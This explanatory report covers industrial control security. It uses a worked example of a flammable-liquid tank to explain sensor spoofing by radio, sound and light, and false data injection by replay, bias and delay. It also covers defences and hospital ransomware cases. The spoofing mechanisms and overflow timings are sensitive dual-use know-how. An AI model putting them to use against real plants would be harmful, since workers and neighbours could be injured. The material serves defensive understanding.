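# How manipulated sensors and AI models in industrial systems cause physical damage and injury

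## Industrial control, and the difference between losing data and causing harm

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines OT as systems and devices that detect or directly cause changes in the physical environment. Power grids, waterworks, refineries, factories and railways all run on OT, while information technology (IT) handles data. If a payroll program computes a wrong figure, the company can correct the employee's pay the next month, but a computer that runs a boiler from a wrong figure can open or close a valve when it shouldn't.

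An attacker who falsifies a measurement, or misleads the software that interprets it, can therefore make machinery cause harm while every component works as designed. Plant owners have long used statistical models and fixed rules. They now add models that learn from data, and some also use language models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the US National Security Agency warns that building AI into operational technology to improve efficiency also creates new risks and openings for disruption.

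### The control loop

The basic unit of industrial control is the control loop, a repeating cycle in which a sensor measures the process, a controller computes a command and an actuator carries it out. IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?*, a vendor's introduction, describes the parts. A temperature sensor changes its electrical resistance as the temperature rises, or generates a small voltage. A transmitter filters out noise, amplifies the signal and scales it to a standard form. The controller compares the result with the setpoint, the value the engineers want, and sends a command. The actuator turns the command into motion, pushing a valve stem or starting a motor. The temperature changes, and the sensor measures it again. The controller acts on a number that stands for the temperature, because it has no access to the temperature itself.

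The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and runs a program to command valves, pumps and motors. Pipelines and other scattered sites tend to use remote terminal units, which send their data to a distant control room by radio, satellite or fibre. Refineries and power stations use distributed control systems, in which many controllers share one plant-wide configuration. Staff follow the process on an operator display, or human-machine interface, which shows readings and alarms and lets them start, stop or adjust equipment. The display usually gets its readings from the controllers, so operators see any sensor error too.

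An invented storage tank gives the cycle some numbers. The tank has a cross-section of 50 m² and a height of 10 m, so it holds 500 m³, and the liquid in it is flammable. With the outlet closed, a pump fills it at 0.05 m³ per second. The level therefore rises at

0.05 m³/s ÷ 50 m² = 0.001 m/s,

or 1 mm per second. A PLC reads the level sensor and stops the pump at 8 m. A separate safety interlock, a device that stops a dangerous action whatever the ordinary controller commands, has its own sensor and trips at 9 m, cutting off the pump.

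The level takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes, to rise from empty to 8 m. If the PLC then fails to stop the pump, the interlock has to act 1,000 seconds later. If the interlock also fails, the liquid reaches the rim after another 1,000 seconds, which is 33 minutes and 20 seconds after the missed stop. From then on, 50 litres of flammable liquid spill over the edge every second.

Now suppose the PLC's sensor reads 1.5 m too low. The program is sound and would stop the pump when the reading reached 8 m, but the true level would then be 9.5 m. The interlock prevents this by cutting off the pump at 9 m. If the error were more than 2 m and there were no interlock, the tank would overflow before the reading reached 8 m, and the PLC would never issue the stop command. An engineer who inspected the PLC afterwards would find no fault in it.

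### The layers of a plant network, and where AI sits

Several network layers separate the level sensor from the office that bills customers for the liquid. Engineers usually number these layers with the Purdue model, from 0 (devices that touch the process) to 5 (the company's business network). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other American and allied agencies, gives examples of AI at each level. The table lists these examples beside the parts of the tank.

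| Level | What sits there | At the tank | Examples of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump | None in the devices themselves; their data trains models and helps to identify deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | The PLC that stops the pump at 8 m | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep a known safe state |
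| 2: local supervision | Supervisory systems, operator displays | The screen that shows the level | Models that pick out early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management, historians (databases of past readings) | The record of every fill | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide IT | Orders, invoices, email | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows; analysis of OT and IT data together |

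The examples include both established and potential uses, so they show where AI can be used but give little indication of how common it is. Machine-learning models, which learn from data to make predictions, are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which respond to requests in ordinary language, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data that the plant has exported from its OT network. AI agents, software that makes decisions and starts actions on its own, are also used at those levels. CISA's definition of AI is broad enough to include the fixed rules that PLCs have run for many years, but its guidance concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents because they complicate safety and security more.

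The randomness in language models is a poor fit for the lower levels of industrial control. CISA notes that engineers usually build it in, so the same input does not always produce the same response. This does no harm in an office assistant, but a tank's pump must stop at 8 m every time.

The level at which a model runs matters less, though, than how its output is used. Suppose a model at level 3 wrongly forecasts that the tank's pump needs no maintenance. A technician postpones a repair, but somebody may notice a worn bearing in the days or weeks that follow. If a model at level 1 instead estimates how much liquid is in the tank and passes the estimate straight to the PLC, an error affects the pump on the next cycle, before anyone has checked it. *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Eurasia Review, similarly argues that an agent with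 permission to write to plant controls carries very different consequences from one that summarises maintenance notes, even if both run on the same language model.

The layers alone also don't keep intruders in the office network away from the process. IBM observes that companies increasingly connect OT to IT networks and the internet, which helps them run their plants but also exposes them to attack. Some connections down to the process are necessary. For instance, an engineer needs a workstation that can reprogram the PLC, and anyone who takes over that workstation can reprogram it too. Eurasia Review notes that a firewall that allows an authorised connection has not determined whether the requested change is legitimate.

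NIST is revising its guidance on operational technology (OT) security. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded advice on AI, machine learning and digital twins (computer models that mirror a physical plant) in OT. The first public draft of the revised guide, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), came out on 21 September 2026 and is open for comment until 30 November.

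### Four outcomes of an attack

The word "cyberattack" covers events as different as a leaked customer list and a burning tank. It helps to separate four outcomes. An attacker may destroy or steal data. Operators may suffer loss of view, when they can no longer see the true state of the process, or loss of control, when they can no longer command it. The attack may damage equipment or the environment. It may also injure or kill people.

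| Outcome | At the tank | Does a backup restore what was lost? | How fast it unfolds | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data lost or stolen | An intruder deletes or copies the fill records | Yes for deleted data, no for stolen data | The theft may be quick; the consequences run for months or years | The company and the people whose details the records hold |
| Loss of view or control | The screen goes dark or shows a false level, or the stop button has no effect | In part: programs and screens return once engineers have checked them, lost production does not | At once, until the checks are complete | Operators, the company, its customers |
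| Damaged equipment or environment | Liquid runs over the rim | No; it takes repair, replacement and clean-up | 2,000 seconds after the missed stop | The company, its insurers, neighbours |
| Injury or death | The vapour ignites while a worker is nearby | No | Seconds after ignition | Workers, patients, residents |

Backups protect against only some kinds of data loss. A company that keeps good copies can undo deletion but not theft, because the thief still has the data. The attack on Synnovis, which runs pathology laboratories for hospitals and doctors' practices in south-east London, shows how long the effects of theft can take to emerge. According to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025), criminals attacked on 3 June 2024 and published stolen files on 20 June. Synnovis obtained an injunction against further use of the files, then needed more than a year to work out whose data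 they contained, because they were fragmentary and in no order. Two years after the theft, Computer Weekly's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* reported that hospital trusts were still disclosing that they had been affected. One in Bedfordshire had just told the public that the thieves held data on nearly 30,000 of its patients.

All of this matters to the patients, but it left time for lawyers, investigators and letters. The tank's operator has only about half an hour to act between the missed stop and the spill, and only if somebody notices the missed stop when it happens. A worker or neighbour injured in a fire may also never have given the company any data, and no decision about passwords or privacy could have protected them.

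These outcomes do not have to occur in order. If the operator display goes dark, the PLC can keep running its program and stop the pump at 8 m, so loss of view alone causes no spill. Damage can also occur without any warning on the screen. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which an intruder changes a controller setting at a waterworks while the display continues to show a normal process. The same article reports an April 2026 US advisory on real intrusions, in which Iranian-affiliated actors interfered with controller files and altered the information on operator displays. Those intrusions disrupted operations and caused financial losses, but the advisory documented no catastrophic physical failure, so they belong with loss of view and control.

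To recover from such an intrusion, the owner has to restore files and also check whether the machinery, the control program and the displays can still be trusted. Having a clean backup of the office network doesn't establish that. NIST has drafted a separate guide for manufacturers on responding to and recovering from attacks on industrial control systems.

### Why the order of priorities changes, and how safety differs from security

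Security specialists divide their task into confidentiality (only the right people can read the information), integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (it is there when somebody needs it). For a company's customer database, confidentiality often comes first. The tank example shows why it usually comes last in OT.

An intruder who copies the level readings learns how full the tank is, which a competitor might pay to know, but copying doesn't affect the liquid. Blocking the readings can cause physical damage. Suppose they stop when the level is 7.9 m, 100 seconds before the PLC should act. If the program stops the pump whenever the signal disappears, the company loses a delivery. If the program keeps the last value, the PLC continues to use 7.9 m and the pump keeps running. The interlock must then act 1,100 seconds after the signal disappeared. Without it, the tank overflows after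 2,100 seconds. Altering the readings is more dangerous still, because the PLC and the operator can react to a missing signal but have nothing to alert them to a plausible false one.

Confidentiality also matters in OT. CISA warns that when a company gathers its operational data in one place, an attacker can use the collection to target physical effects more precisely. A thief could use a record of every fill to work out when the tank is nearly full and how long each fill takes. Stealing the record would cause no immediate harm, but it would make a later attack easier.

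CISA uses "security" to mean protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. It always uses "safety" to mean functional safety, which concerns physical systems that can harm people or property. A plant can fail at one without failing at the other. If the tank's level sensor sticks because of corrosion and the interlock is out of order, the tank overflows without any intruder. If a thief copies the fill records for a year, security has failed, but the tank is as safe as before.

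Safety engineers traditionally plan for parts that wear out or break by chance, and two independent parts seldom do so in the same hour. An attacker can choose when to cause a fault and may be able to disable both parts at once. A safety analysis that leaves out attackers can therefore greatly underestimate the plant's overall risk, even if it assesses hazards such as corrosion correctly.

Security measures can also endanger safety. A common rule in IT is to refuse access when in doubt, so nobody gets in if the system that checks identities fails. A Eurasia Review article argues that plants cannot apply this rule everywhere, because a pump, a furnace or a railway may need to keep running in a defined way when outside services fail. It recommends withdrawing remote permission to edit a controller while keeping the local control loop and the independent safety functions running. Stopping the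 pump is safe in the tank example, but it would be dangerous if the pump were sending cooling water to a hot reactor.

### Cases on the boundary

Now suppose ransomware locks the office computers of the company that owns the tank. Ransomware is software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The PLC, the interlock and the operator display still work. The managers stop the pump anyway, because they cannot tell whether the intruders have reached the plant network, or because they can no longer keep track of who has ordered what. Customers go without the liquid for a week.

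No false data entered the control loop here, and the operators kept control throughout and used it to stop the pump. Physically, this is the best available outcome. It is still more than a data loss, because customers lost a physical supply, and a shortage of fuel or medicine can do harm far from the plant. The case is an interruption of service, which a backup mostly fixes. Whether stopping the pump was a good precaution depends on what the plant supplies and how much the managers knew about the intrusion when they ordered it.

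A hospital is harder to shut down safely than a tank. On 26 October 2026, the University of New Mexico's health system detected a breach at about 11:30 a.m., and some 40 minutes later its administrators asked staff to shut down and unplug their computers. Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026) reports that the health system, which runs the state's only top-level trauma centre, diverted ambulances and cancelled all of that day's clinic appointments. By evening it had announced that every hospital was open. An extortion group claims to have taken student and employee data, which remains unconfirmed, but for patients in the diverted ambulances, the length of the drive mattered more that afternoon than any data theft.

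A boil-water notice is harder to classify. A water utility issues one when it cannot confirm that its water is safe, and the cause may be a burst main, a failed pump or an intruder who has made the treatment plant's readings unreliable. The notice alone does not prove an attack or contamination. If the water turns out to have been clean, the event was a loss of view that inconvenienced and worried the public. Restoring the utility's computers from a backup would not lift the notice, because only fresh samples can show whether the water is safe. If people fell ill from drinking contaminated water before the warning, the event counts as an injury. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports recent attacks on water systems in at least 12 U.S. states.

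Hospital ransomware is the hardest test of the distinction between losing data and causing harm, because an attack on computers that control no machinery may still kill. In 2020, one such attack seemed for some weeks to have done so. On 10 September, an apparently misdirected ransomware attack brought down the computers of Düsseldorf University Hospital. The next day the hospital could not take a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. Her ambulance crew drove her to Wuppertal instead, 32 kilometres away according to CCDCOE's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, a case note from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. The diversion delayed her treatment by an hour and she died that night, according to an Associated Press report cited in TechTarget's *Potential ransomware-related death still under investigation*. Prosecutors in Cologne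 opened an investigation for negligent homicide, and the New York Times wrote of the first known death from a cyberattack.

The investigation did not confirm this. In November, Christoph Hebbecker of the prosecutor's office told TechTarget that a causal link "could not be established". The chief prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, went further in an interview with Wired UK, saying that the delay had no relevance to the outcome and that her illness was the sole cause of death (quoted in Pressman, 2020, *Fact check*). According to a passage from the same article reproduced in Schneier (2020), *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death*, he concluded from an autopsy, consultations with medical professionals and a minute-by-minute reconstruction that she would have died at any hospital. Düsseldorf does not count as a death by ransomware on either prosecutor's account, although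 Microsoft cited the case in a blog post on the dangers of cyberattacks only days before Pressman published his correction.

The Synnovis attack of 2024 has a better-supported link to a death. The attackers stole data and sharply cut the company's capacity to process blood tests. The attack delayed more than 11,000 outpatient and elective appointments, according to NHS England, and Synnovis did not fully restore its services until December. King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust investigated the care of one patient who died unexpectedly during the disruption. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that the trust found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result, which it attributed to the attack. The BBC also cites Health Service Journal figures that link nearly 600 incidents to the attack. Of these, 170 affected patient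 care. One involved severe harm, 14 involved moderate harm and the rest involved low harm.

The official investigation in London named the effects of the Synnovis attack among the factors in a patient's death, while the one in Cologne found no causal link in the Düsseldorf case. The findings differ partly because the two inquiries asked different questions. A prosecutor has to show that the attack caused the death, whereas patient-safety investigators look for everything that contributed to it so that the hospital can improve. Contributing to a death is a weaker claim than causing it, and in the London case the trust has not said that the patient would have lived if the result had come promptly.

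The attack on Synnovis could also harm patients in much the same way as the one on the tank could cause harm. A blood test is a measurement that a doctor uses to decide on treatment, and the treatment acts on the patient. The attack made results unavailable or late, so decisions had to wait. Nobody is known to have altered a result. A doctor who knows that a result is missing can chase it, repeat the test or treat on suspicion, but has no reason to do any of these things if the result is false and plausible.

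## Spoofing a sensor by interfering with what it measures

Sensor spoofing means making a sensor report a false value by physically interfering with the sensor or its signal. The reading can therefore be false but plausible before any computer handles it. The attacker needs no password, because the interference travels as sound, radio waves or light. Altering a correct reading on the network, by contrast, requires access to a device or a cable.

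The simplest method is to change the real conditions around the sensor. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a 2020 review by Yan, Shin and colleagues, gives the example of aiming a hairdryer at a thermocouple, a type of temperature sensor. The thermocouple correctly measures the heated air around it, but the rest of the room is at a different temperature. A better sensor would not prevent this, so the review focuses on what it calls transduction attacks, in which the sensor's own circuitry converts the attacker's signal into a false electrical one.

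### From the liquid to a number

Suppose the tank's level sensor produces 1 millivolt for every metre of liquid. At 8 m it produces 8 millivolts, which an amplifier boosts to 8 volts. An analogue-to-digital converter measures the filtered voltage at regular intervals, and the sensor's built-in software, or firmware, converts each measurement to metres for the PLC. If interference lowers the signal by 1.5 millivolts before it reaches the amplifier, the firmware reports 6.5 m instead of 8 m.

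Digital chips tolerate such small disturbances. As Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) explain in *Ghost Talk*, a processor that runs on 2 volts may treat anything above 1 volt as a one and anything below as a zero. A disturbance of a few millivolts rarely changes a digit, but it can swamp an analogue signal that is only a few millivolts itself.

| Stage | What it does | How a false signal can enter or form |
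|---|---|---|
| Transducer | Turns a physical quantity into a small voltage | Sound shakes its moving parts, or light strikes a light-sensitive element |
| Wire to the amplifier | Carries the small voltage | The wire acts as an antenna for radio waves |
| Amplifier | Enlarges the voltage | Overload or uneven response turns an oscillation into a steady error |
| Low-pass filter | Removes fast fluctuations | Some fast fluctuations get through weakened, and a steady error passes in full |
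| Analogue-to-digital converter | Samples the voltage and outputs numbers | Regular sampling makes a fast oscillation look slow or constant |
| Firmware | Converts the numbers and sends them on | It usually has nothing to compare them with |

The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) separates in-band from out-of-band injection. In-band signals lie in the range the sensor is built to measure, such as light from a bright LED that blinds a light sensor. Out-of-band signals lie outside that range, and the sensor's filter should remove them. They do harm only if some component converts them into something that resembles a real measurement.

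### How a fast oscillation becomes a steady error

The liquid in the tank rises by 1 mm per second, while a sound wave may oscillate thousands of times per second and a radio wave hundreds of millions of times. An oscillation raises the sensor's reading as much as it lowers it, so its effect should average out to zero. Saturation, rectification and aliasing can each prevent this.

Saturation occurs when a signal exceeds what a component can handle. Suppose interference flips between +4 and −4 units, but the amplifier limits its output to between −2 and +3. The output now averages +0.5 instead of zero. The filter removes the flipping and leaves that average as a steady error, which looks like a real measurement. Stronger interference can hide the true signal altogether.

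Rectification needs no overload. An ideal amplifier responds equally to positive and negative inputs, but real transistors do not. If the output for an input x is x + 0.1x², inputs of +1 and −1 give +1.1 and −0.9, which average +0.1. Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Trick or Heat?*, give the corresponding formula for one common type of transistor:

extra current = (V ÷ V_T)² × I ÷ 4.

Here V is the amplitude of the interference, I is the transistor's normal current and V_T is a constant, about 25.7 millivolts at 25 °C. Interference of 5 millivolts raises the current by about 0.9%, and doubling the amplitude quadruples the increase. A filter placed after the amplifier cannot remove the error, because by then it is as steady as a real temperature signal.

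Aliasing happens in the converter. Suppose the converter samples the tank's signal 10 times per second and the interference also oscillates 10 times per second. Every sample then falls at the same point in the wave's cycle. If the wave lowers the reading by 1.5 m at that point, every reading is 1.5 m too low. If the interference oscillates 11 times per second instead, each sample falls a tenth of a cycle further along the wave than the last, so the readings rise and fall once per second.

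In general, the false signal's apparent frequency is the difference between its true frequency and the nearest whole multiple of the sampling rate. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *WALNUT* with a converter that samples 1,500 times per second. A 5,000 Hz wave looks like a 500 Hz wave, and a 4,500 Hz wave looks constant because its frequency is three times the sampling rate. Designers put a low-pass filter before the converter to prevent this, but no real filter passes everything below its limit and blocks everything above it.

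### The founding experiments

Engineers had long known that lightning, electric trains and strong transmitters can disturb electronics. Foo Kune and colleagues investigated whether a weak transmitter could produce a false sensor reading by imitating a real measurement signal. Using an amplifier of about 10 watts, they tested three implantable defibrillators and a pacemaker. In open air, a false heartbeat signal stopped all four devices from pacing at distances of 0.7 to 1.6 m. One defibrillator also delivered a shock in response to a false heart rhythm.

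The attack's range shrank sharply in conditions more like those inside a human body. No device stopped pacing when the researchers submerged it fully in salt water, and a defibrillator implanted in a synthetic human responded only within 8 cm. The researchers concluded that the findings did not reveal an urgent risk to public health.

The same team also injected sound into webcams and a Bluetooth headset from 1 to 2 m away, using less than 0.1 watts. A music-recognition service identified a song that no one had played in the room. The medical devices required more power because their filters forced the researchers to transmit at low frequencies, which circuits pick up poorly. The consumer devices mostly had no such filters.

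Trippel and colleagues studied how sound affects accelerometers, chips that measure acceleration from the movement of a tiny mass on springs. Plants use accelerometers to detect worn bearings in pumps and motors. Sound at the mass's natural frequency shakes it, much as well-timed pushes move a swing. The team tested two samples of each of 20 models from five manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, with a loudspeaker 10 cm away at about 110 decibels.

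Fifteen of the 20 models gave fluctuating false readings, which the team could steady through aliasing. Thirteen of the 20 gave constant false readings, which the team attributed to saturated amplifiers. Control through aliasing lasted a second or two on digital sensors, whose irregular sampling kept disrupting it, and up to 30 seconds on others. Control through saturation lasted as long as the sound did. The team used both methods to make stationary accelerometers trace the word "WALNUT" in their output. It also steered a toy car by playing a sound file on the phone that controlled the car.

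The 2019 experiments by Tu and colleagues came closest to an industrial control loop. An infant incubator measures a baby's skin temperature and turns its heater up or down to hold a setpoint. The researchers aimed radio waves of up to 4 watts at an incubator. When the waves lowered the skin reading, the incubator heated the cabin to 38.5 °C in under 10 minutes. When the waves raised the reading, with the antenna 1 m away, the incubator cooled the cabin from 36 °C to 29 °C. Nurses commonly check a newborn's temperature every four hours. Tu and colleagues cite cases of newborns who died when incubators overheated because of ordinary thermostat failures, not attacks.

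No alarm sounded in these tests. One alarm compared the skin temperature reading with the setpoint, but the researchers were falsifying that reading. Another used a separate air sensor and would have sounded above 38.5 °C, which limited how far an attacker could heat the cabin undetected. The incubator had no alarm for low temperature, and the cabin cooled almost to room temperature.

Yan and colleagues later described such experiments in a common notation. They treat each component as a function that takes the signal from the previous component, adds noise and passes on a result. If x is the true physical input, n the ordinary noise and a′ the noise that the attacker injects, the sensor reports

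y = f(x, n + a′).

An attack uses some steps to inject a signal and, where necessary, others to shape it into a believable reading. Saturation and aliasing are shaping steps. Many attacks need five steps or fewer, and each step depends on the ones before it, so a designer who blocks one can stop the whole attack. The notation for these steps also lets engineers look for untried combinations.

Radio interference can enter a sensor's circuit through its wiring, and this route is hard to model. Designers know how their amplifier treats its intended input, but they can't easily predict how well a particular wire will pick up a radio wave. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (2019) points out that researchers report their set-ups and success rates inconsistently, which makes published attacks hard to compare.

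### Pressure, flow and position sensors, and the lidar on mobile robots

Researchers have spoofed sensors for several other quantities that plants measure, though often in medical or automotive devices. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor hardware, reports that researchers have spoofed pressure sensors with lasers, because light can produce a current inside the chip. A closed metal housing would keep the light out. For flow, Trippel and colleagues cite an experiment in which infrared light aimed at an infusion pump's drop counter made the pump give too much medicine. The counter detects falling drops with a beam of light. For position and speed, they cite false readings from the magnetic wheel sensors of anti-lock brakes.

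Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Light travels about 30 cm per nanosecond, so an echo after 20 nanoseconds means an object is 3 m away. Mobile robots use lidar to slow down or stop when a person comes close. An attacker can send light that imitates an echo and makes the lidar detect an object that isn't there, or can saturate the detector with light and blind it. Yan and colleagues list successful experiments of both kinds, all on lidars for cars.

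A false object would make a factory robot stop, which interrupts production but usually hurts nobody. Blinding the sensor is more dangerous if the robot treats missing echoes as open space, because it could then drive into a person. If it treats them as a fault, it stops. The automotive experiments show that light can spoof this way of measuring distance, but not how a factory robot's safety scanner, which may have its own fault checks, would respond.

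Yan and colleagues include randomised transmission among the ways to detect injection. Varying a lidar's pulses at random makes it harder for an attacker to send a convincing echo, but bright light can still blind the detector.

### Why encryption does not correct a false measurement

Suppose the tank's sensor encrypts and digitally signs every reading. The liquid stands at 8 m, but interference makes the sensor measure 6.5 m. The firmware signs this false reading, and the PLC correctly confirms that the message came from the right sensor and that nobody altered it on the way. The PLC therefore accepts the reading and keeps the pump running.

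Giechaskiel and Rasmussen write in *Taxonomy and challenges of out-of-band signal injection attacks and defenses* (2019) that the conversion of a physical quantity into an analogue one "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". Authentication requires a sender with a secret key, and a physical source such as the liquid in a tank does not have one.

The wire between a sensor and the first chip that can encrypt its signal is another gap in protection. *Fingerprinting Analog IoT Sensors for Secret-Free Authentication* (2020) proposes sending alternating currents into the sensor and recognising it by its response. This can reveal a swapped sensor, but it would help less against radio interference, which leaves the genuine sensor in place.

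*Sensor Security* (2022), a review of defences, suggests scrambling the physical signal with a key before it reaches the transducer. This is easiest to imagine for a lidar, which could put a secret pattern in its pulses and check the echoes for it. It is harder to see how this would work for a thermometer, which doesn't emit the heat it measures.

Actuators, at the other end of the control loop, have the same problem. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (2022) notes that the wires to an actuator also pick up radio waves and that the actuator responds to whatever signal it receives. A motor could therefore turn the wrong way even if the sensor reading and the command were both correct.

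### What limits these attacks outside the laboratory

Distance limits these attacks because the power that reaches a sensor from a transmitter falls with the square of the distance. Tu and colleagues measured how far away a 4-watt transmitter could still shift a reading by half a degree. That distance ranged from 0.25 m for a 3D printer to 16.2 m for a general-purpose temperature controller, although they estimated the longest distances because their room was too small. A thermal chamber for manufacturing and laboratory use was vulnerable only within 0.3 m. Radio waves had no steady effect on the platinum resistance thermometer they tested, a type common in industry, until the researchers fed the signal directly into its terminals.

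More power or a better antenna extends the range of an electromagnetic attack. Foo Kune and colleagues calculated that a 1-watt signal could reach a poorly protected circuit from over 50 m away, but they demonstrated their attacks only at 1 to 2 m. In their survey, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen say electromagnetic attacks should in theory have a longer range than optical or acoustic ones. A laser can still reach far if nothing blocks its path, and the 2025 *SoK* cites attacks on microphones from up to 25 m. It also reports that interference can travel relatively far along cables.

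The attacker also needs to know how the sensor behaves. The 2025 *SoK* classifies electromagnetic injection as a "white-box" attack, which requires knowledge of the circuit's internals, whereas blinding an optical sensor requires very little knowledge. Testing a copy of the device can partly make up for not knowing its internals. Foo Kune and colleagues found a suitable signal for a webcam by experiment, without a circuit diagram, and Trippel and colleagues found that two samples of the same accelerometer model behaved alike. Tu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could watch the temperature display while adjusting the signal, which someone outside a refinery fence usually can't do.

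To cause a spill, the false reading would also have to last for over half an hour after the tank should have stopped filling. A deception of 30 seconds would raise the level by only an extra 3 cm. A short deception could do more harm to a machine that reacts within seconds.

These limits make physical spoofing a poor way to attack many plants at once, because an attacker has to bring equipment close to each sensor. Metal housings and cabinets also give plant sensors protection that a webcam lacks. But a plant can be more exposed than a laboratory bench in other ways, because long sensor cables can act as antennas and some pumping stations and pipeline sites have no staff nearby to notice an attacker's transmitter. The published experiments are evidence that widely used types of circuit have this weakness. They don't establish a reliable attack range for a particular industrial transmitter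 in its housing, so its owner would have to test that.

An attacker in the supply chain could avoid some of these difficulties. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes a hidden weakness added to a sensor's analogue circuit before delivery. The sensor works normally until a chosen physical signal activates the weakness, then fails or reports false values. Ordinary acceptance tests could miss the weakness because they check normal behaviour. It is difficult for the attacker to make the trigger work reliably amid noise without reducing the sensor's accuracy.

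### Defences and their weaknesses

Shielding surrounds the circuit with metal to keep radio waves out. Foo Kune and colleagues coated a webcam with a conducting layer, leaving large holes for the lens, buttons and microphone. Even with these holes, an attacker would have needed about 10,000 times the power for the same effect. An attacker with the same power would have to be 100 times closer, at 1 cm instead of 1 m, because of the inverse-square law.

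Shielding is weak at its openings. The incubator had aluminium panels, but radio waves could enter through its control panel, sensor sockets and air holes. A laboratory oven was vulnerable because of small gaps between its metal panels. Foam can protect a sensor against sound, but it takes up space. An opaque cover cannot protect a lidar, because the lidar's own light has to pass in and out.

A filter removes signals at frequencies the sensor doesn't need to measure. In tests by Foo Kune and colleagues, a filter also weakened the interference about 10,000-fold. The filter has to come before the amplifier to prevent rectification, and it cannot remove interference at frequencies the sensor measures without removing real measurements too. Trippel and colleagues note that lowering the cutoff frequency of an accelerometer's filter would block more sound but also hide some vibrations the sensor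 is supposed to detect.

With randomised sampling, the converter waits a short, unpredictable time before each measurement. The samples then fall at different points in the interfering wave, and averaging them cancels most of the error. Trippel and colleagues showed that this greatly weakened false signals on two accelerometers. The method requires software that can control when the converter samples, and it protects only against aliasing. Saturation and rectification produce a constant error, which changing the sample times does not remove.

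Another defence measures the interference separately. *Transduction Shield* (2021) adds a dummy circuit that picks up the same radio interference as the real sensor but does not respond to the quantity the sensor measures. The system can use the dummy's output to detect and correct the error. How well the correction works depends on how closely the two circuits match.

Foo Kune and colleagues also proposed checking whether a reading responds properly to an action. The PLC at the tank could pause the pump for a minute and check that the measured level stops rising. This would expose a false signal that kept climbing, but not a constant error of 1.5 m.

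Redundant sensors help only if the same interference does not mislead them all. Suppose the tank's PLC and its interlock use identical level sensors, and radio waves lower both readings by 2.5 m. When the liquid reaches the rim at 10 m, both sensors show 7.5 m. The PLC acts at a reading of 8 m and the interlock at 9 m, so the tank overflows even though both work as designed. A mechanical float switch at 9 m would stop the pump, because the rising liquid moves it directly and it has no millivolt signal to disturb.

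Sensors of different physical types can share a weakness. Yan and colleagues point out that microphones and thermocouples often use similar amplifiers, so the same kind of interference may work on both. Shared cables, power supplies or converters cause the same problem. When two sensors disagree, an operator also cannot tell from their readings alone which one is wrong. The tank's owner can stop the pump when they differ, but a process that has to keep running may need a third sensor and a majority vote, which an attacker can control by spoofing two of the three.

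*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) measured how much comparing different sensors helps detect anomalies. The researchers used recordings from 17 channels of a hydraulic rig, including temperature and vibration, and altered the data rather than the physical signals. A detector that made eight comparisons between channels caught 82.8% of random errors in a single channel. But in 64.7% of the cases examined, an attacker who controlled one to four chosen channels could make a small coordinated change that shifted a prediction about the equipment's condition with almost no effect on the detector. When the detector used all 85 available comparisons, the researchers found no such blind spots.

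## Sending false readings to controllers and operators

False data injection means altering a reading after the sensor has produced it, in a device or on the network. The attacker does not need a transmitter near the sensor, but does need access to a gateway, a PLC or an engineer's computer. A single intrusion can affect readings from many sensors, and shielding the sensors does not prevent this.

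Who receives the false value depends on where the attacker alters it. If the attacker alters it between the tank's level sensor and the PLC, it reaches both the PLC and the operator display. Altering it between the PLC and the display misleads only the operator, as in the display tampering that the US advisory of April 2026 reported. An attacker who has taken over the PLC can run the pump while sending normal-looking readings to the display.

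### Replay, bias and delay

In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine readings and sends them again later. Suppose an attacker records the tank's level for a minute while it stands at 5 m with the pump off. When the pump next runs, the attacker plays the recording in a loop. The PLC keeps receiving 5 m and never stops the pump, so the liquid reaches the rim after 5,000 seconds. The recording looks genuine because it contains the sensor's usual small fluctuations. Replay works best on a steady process, since a loop recorded during a fill would jump back to its starting level every minute.

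Adding a bias means shifting each true reading by some amount. A sudden shift of 1.5 m is easy to notice, so a careful attacker lets the error grow. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, studied false data in Melbourne's pedestrian counters, but their formula for a growing bias fits a tank equally well:

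a(t) = β × min(1, (t − t₀) ÷ ρ).

The error a starts from zero at time t₀, grows steadily for a period ρ and then stays at its final size β.

In a delay attack, the attacker passes on true readings late. If every reading reaches the PLC 600 seconds late, the PLC stops the pump when the true level is 8.6 m. A delay of 2,000 seconds lets the liquid reach the rim. A digital signature on each reading stays valid because the value is unchanged, but a trustworthy time stamp would reveal the delay. In a fast process, a much shorter delay can do harm, because the controller keeps correcting errors that have already passed and may push the process further from its target.

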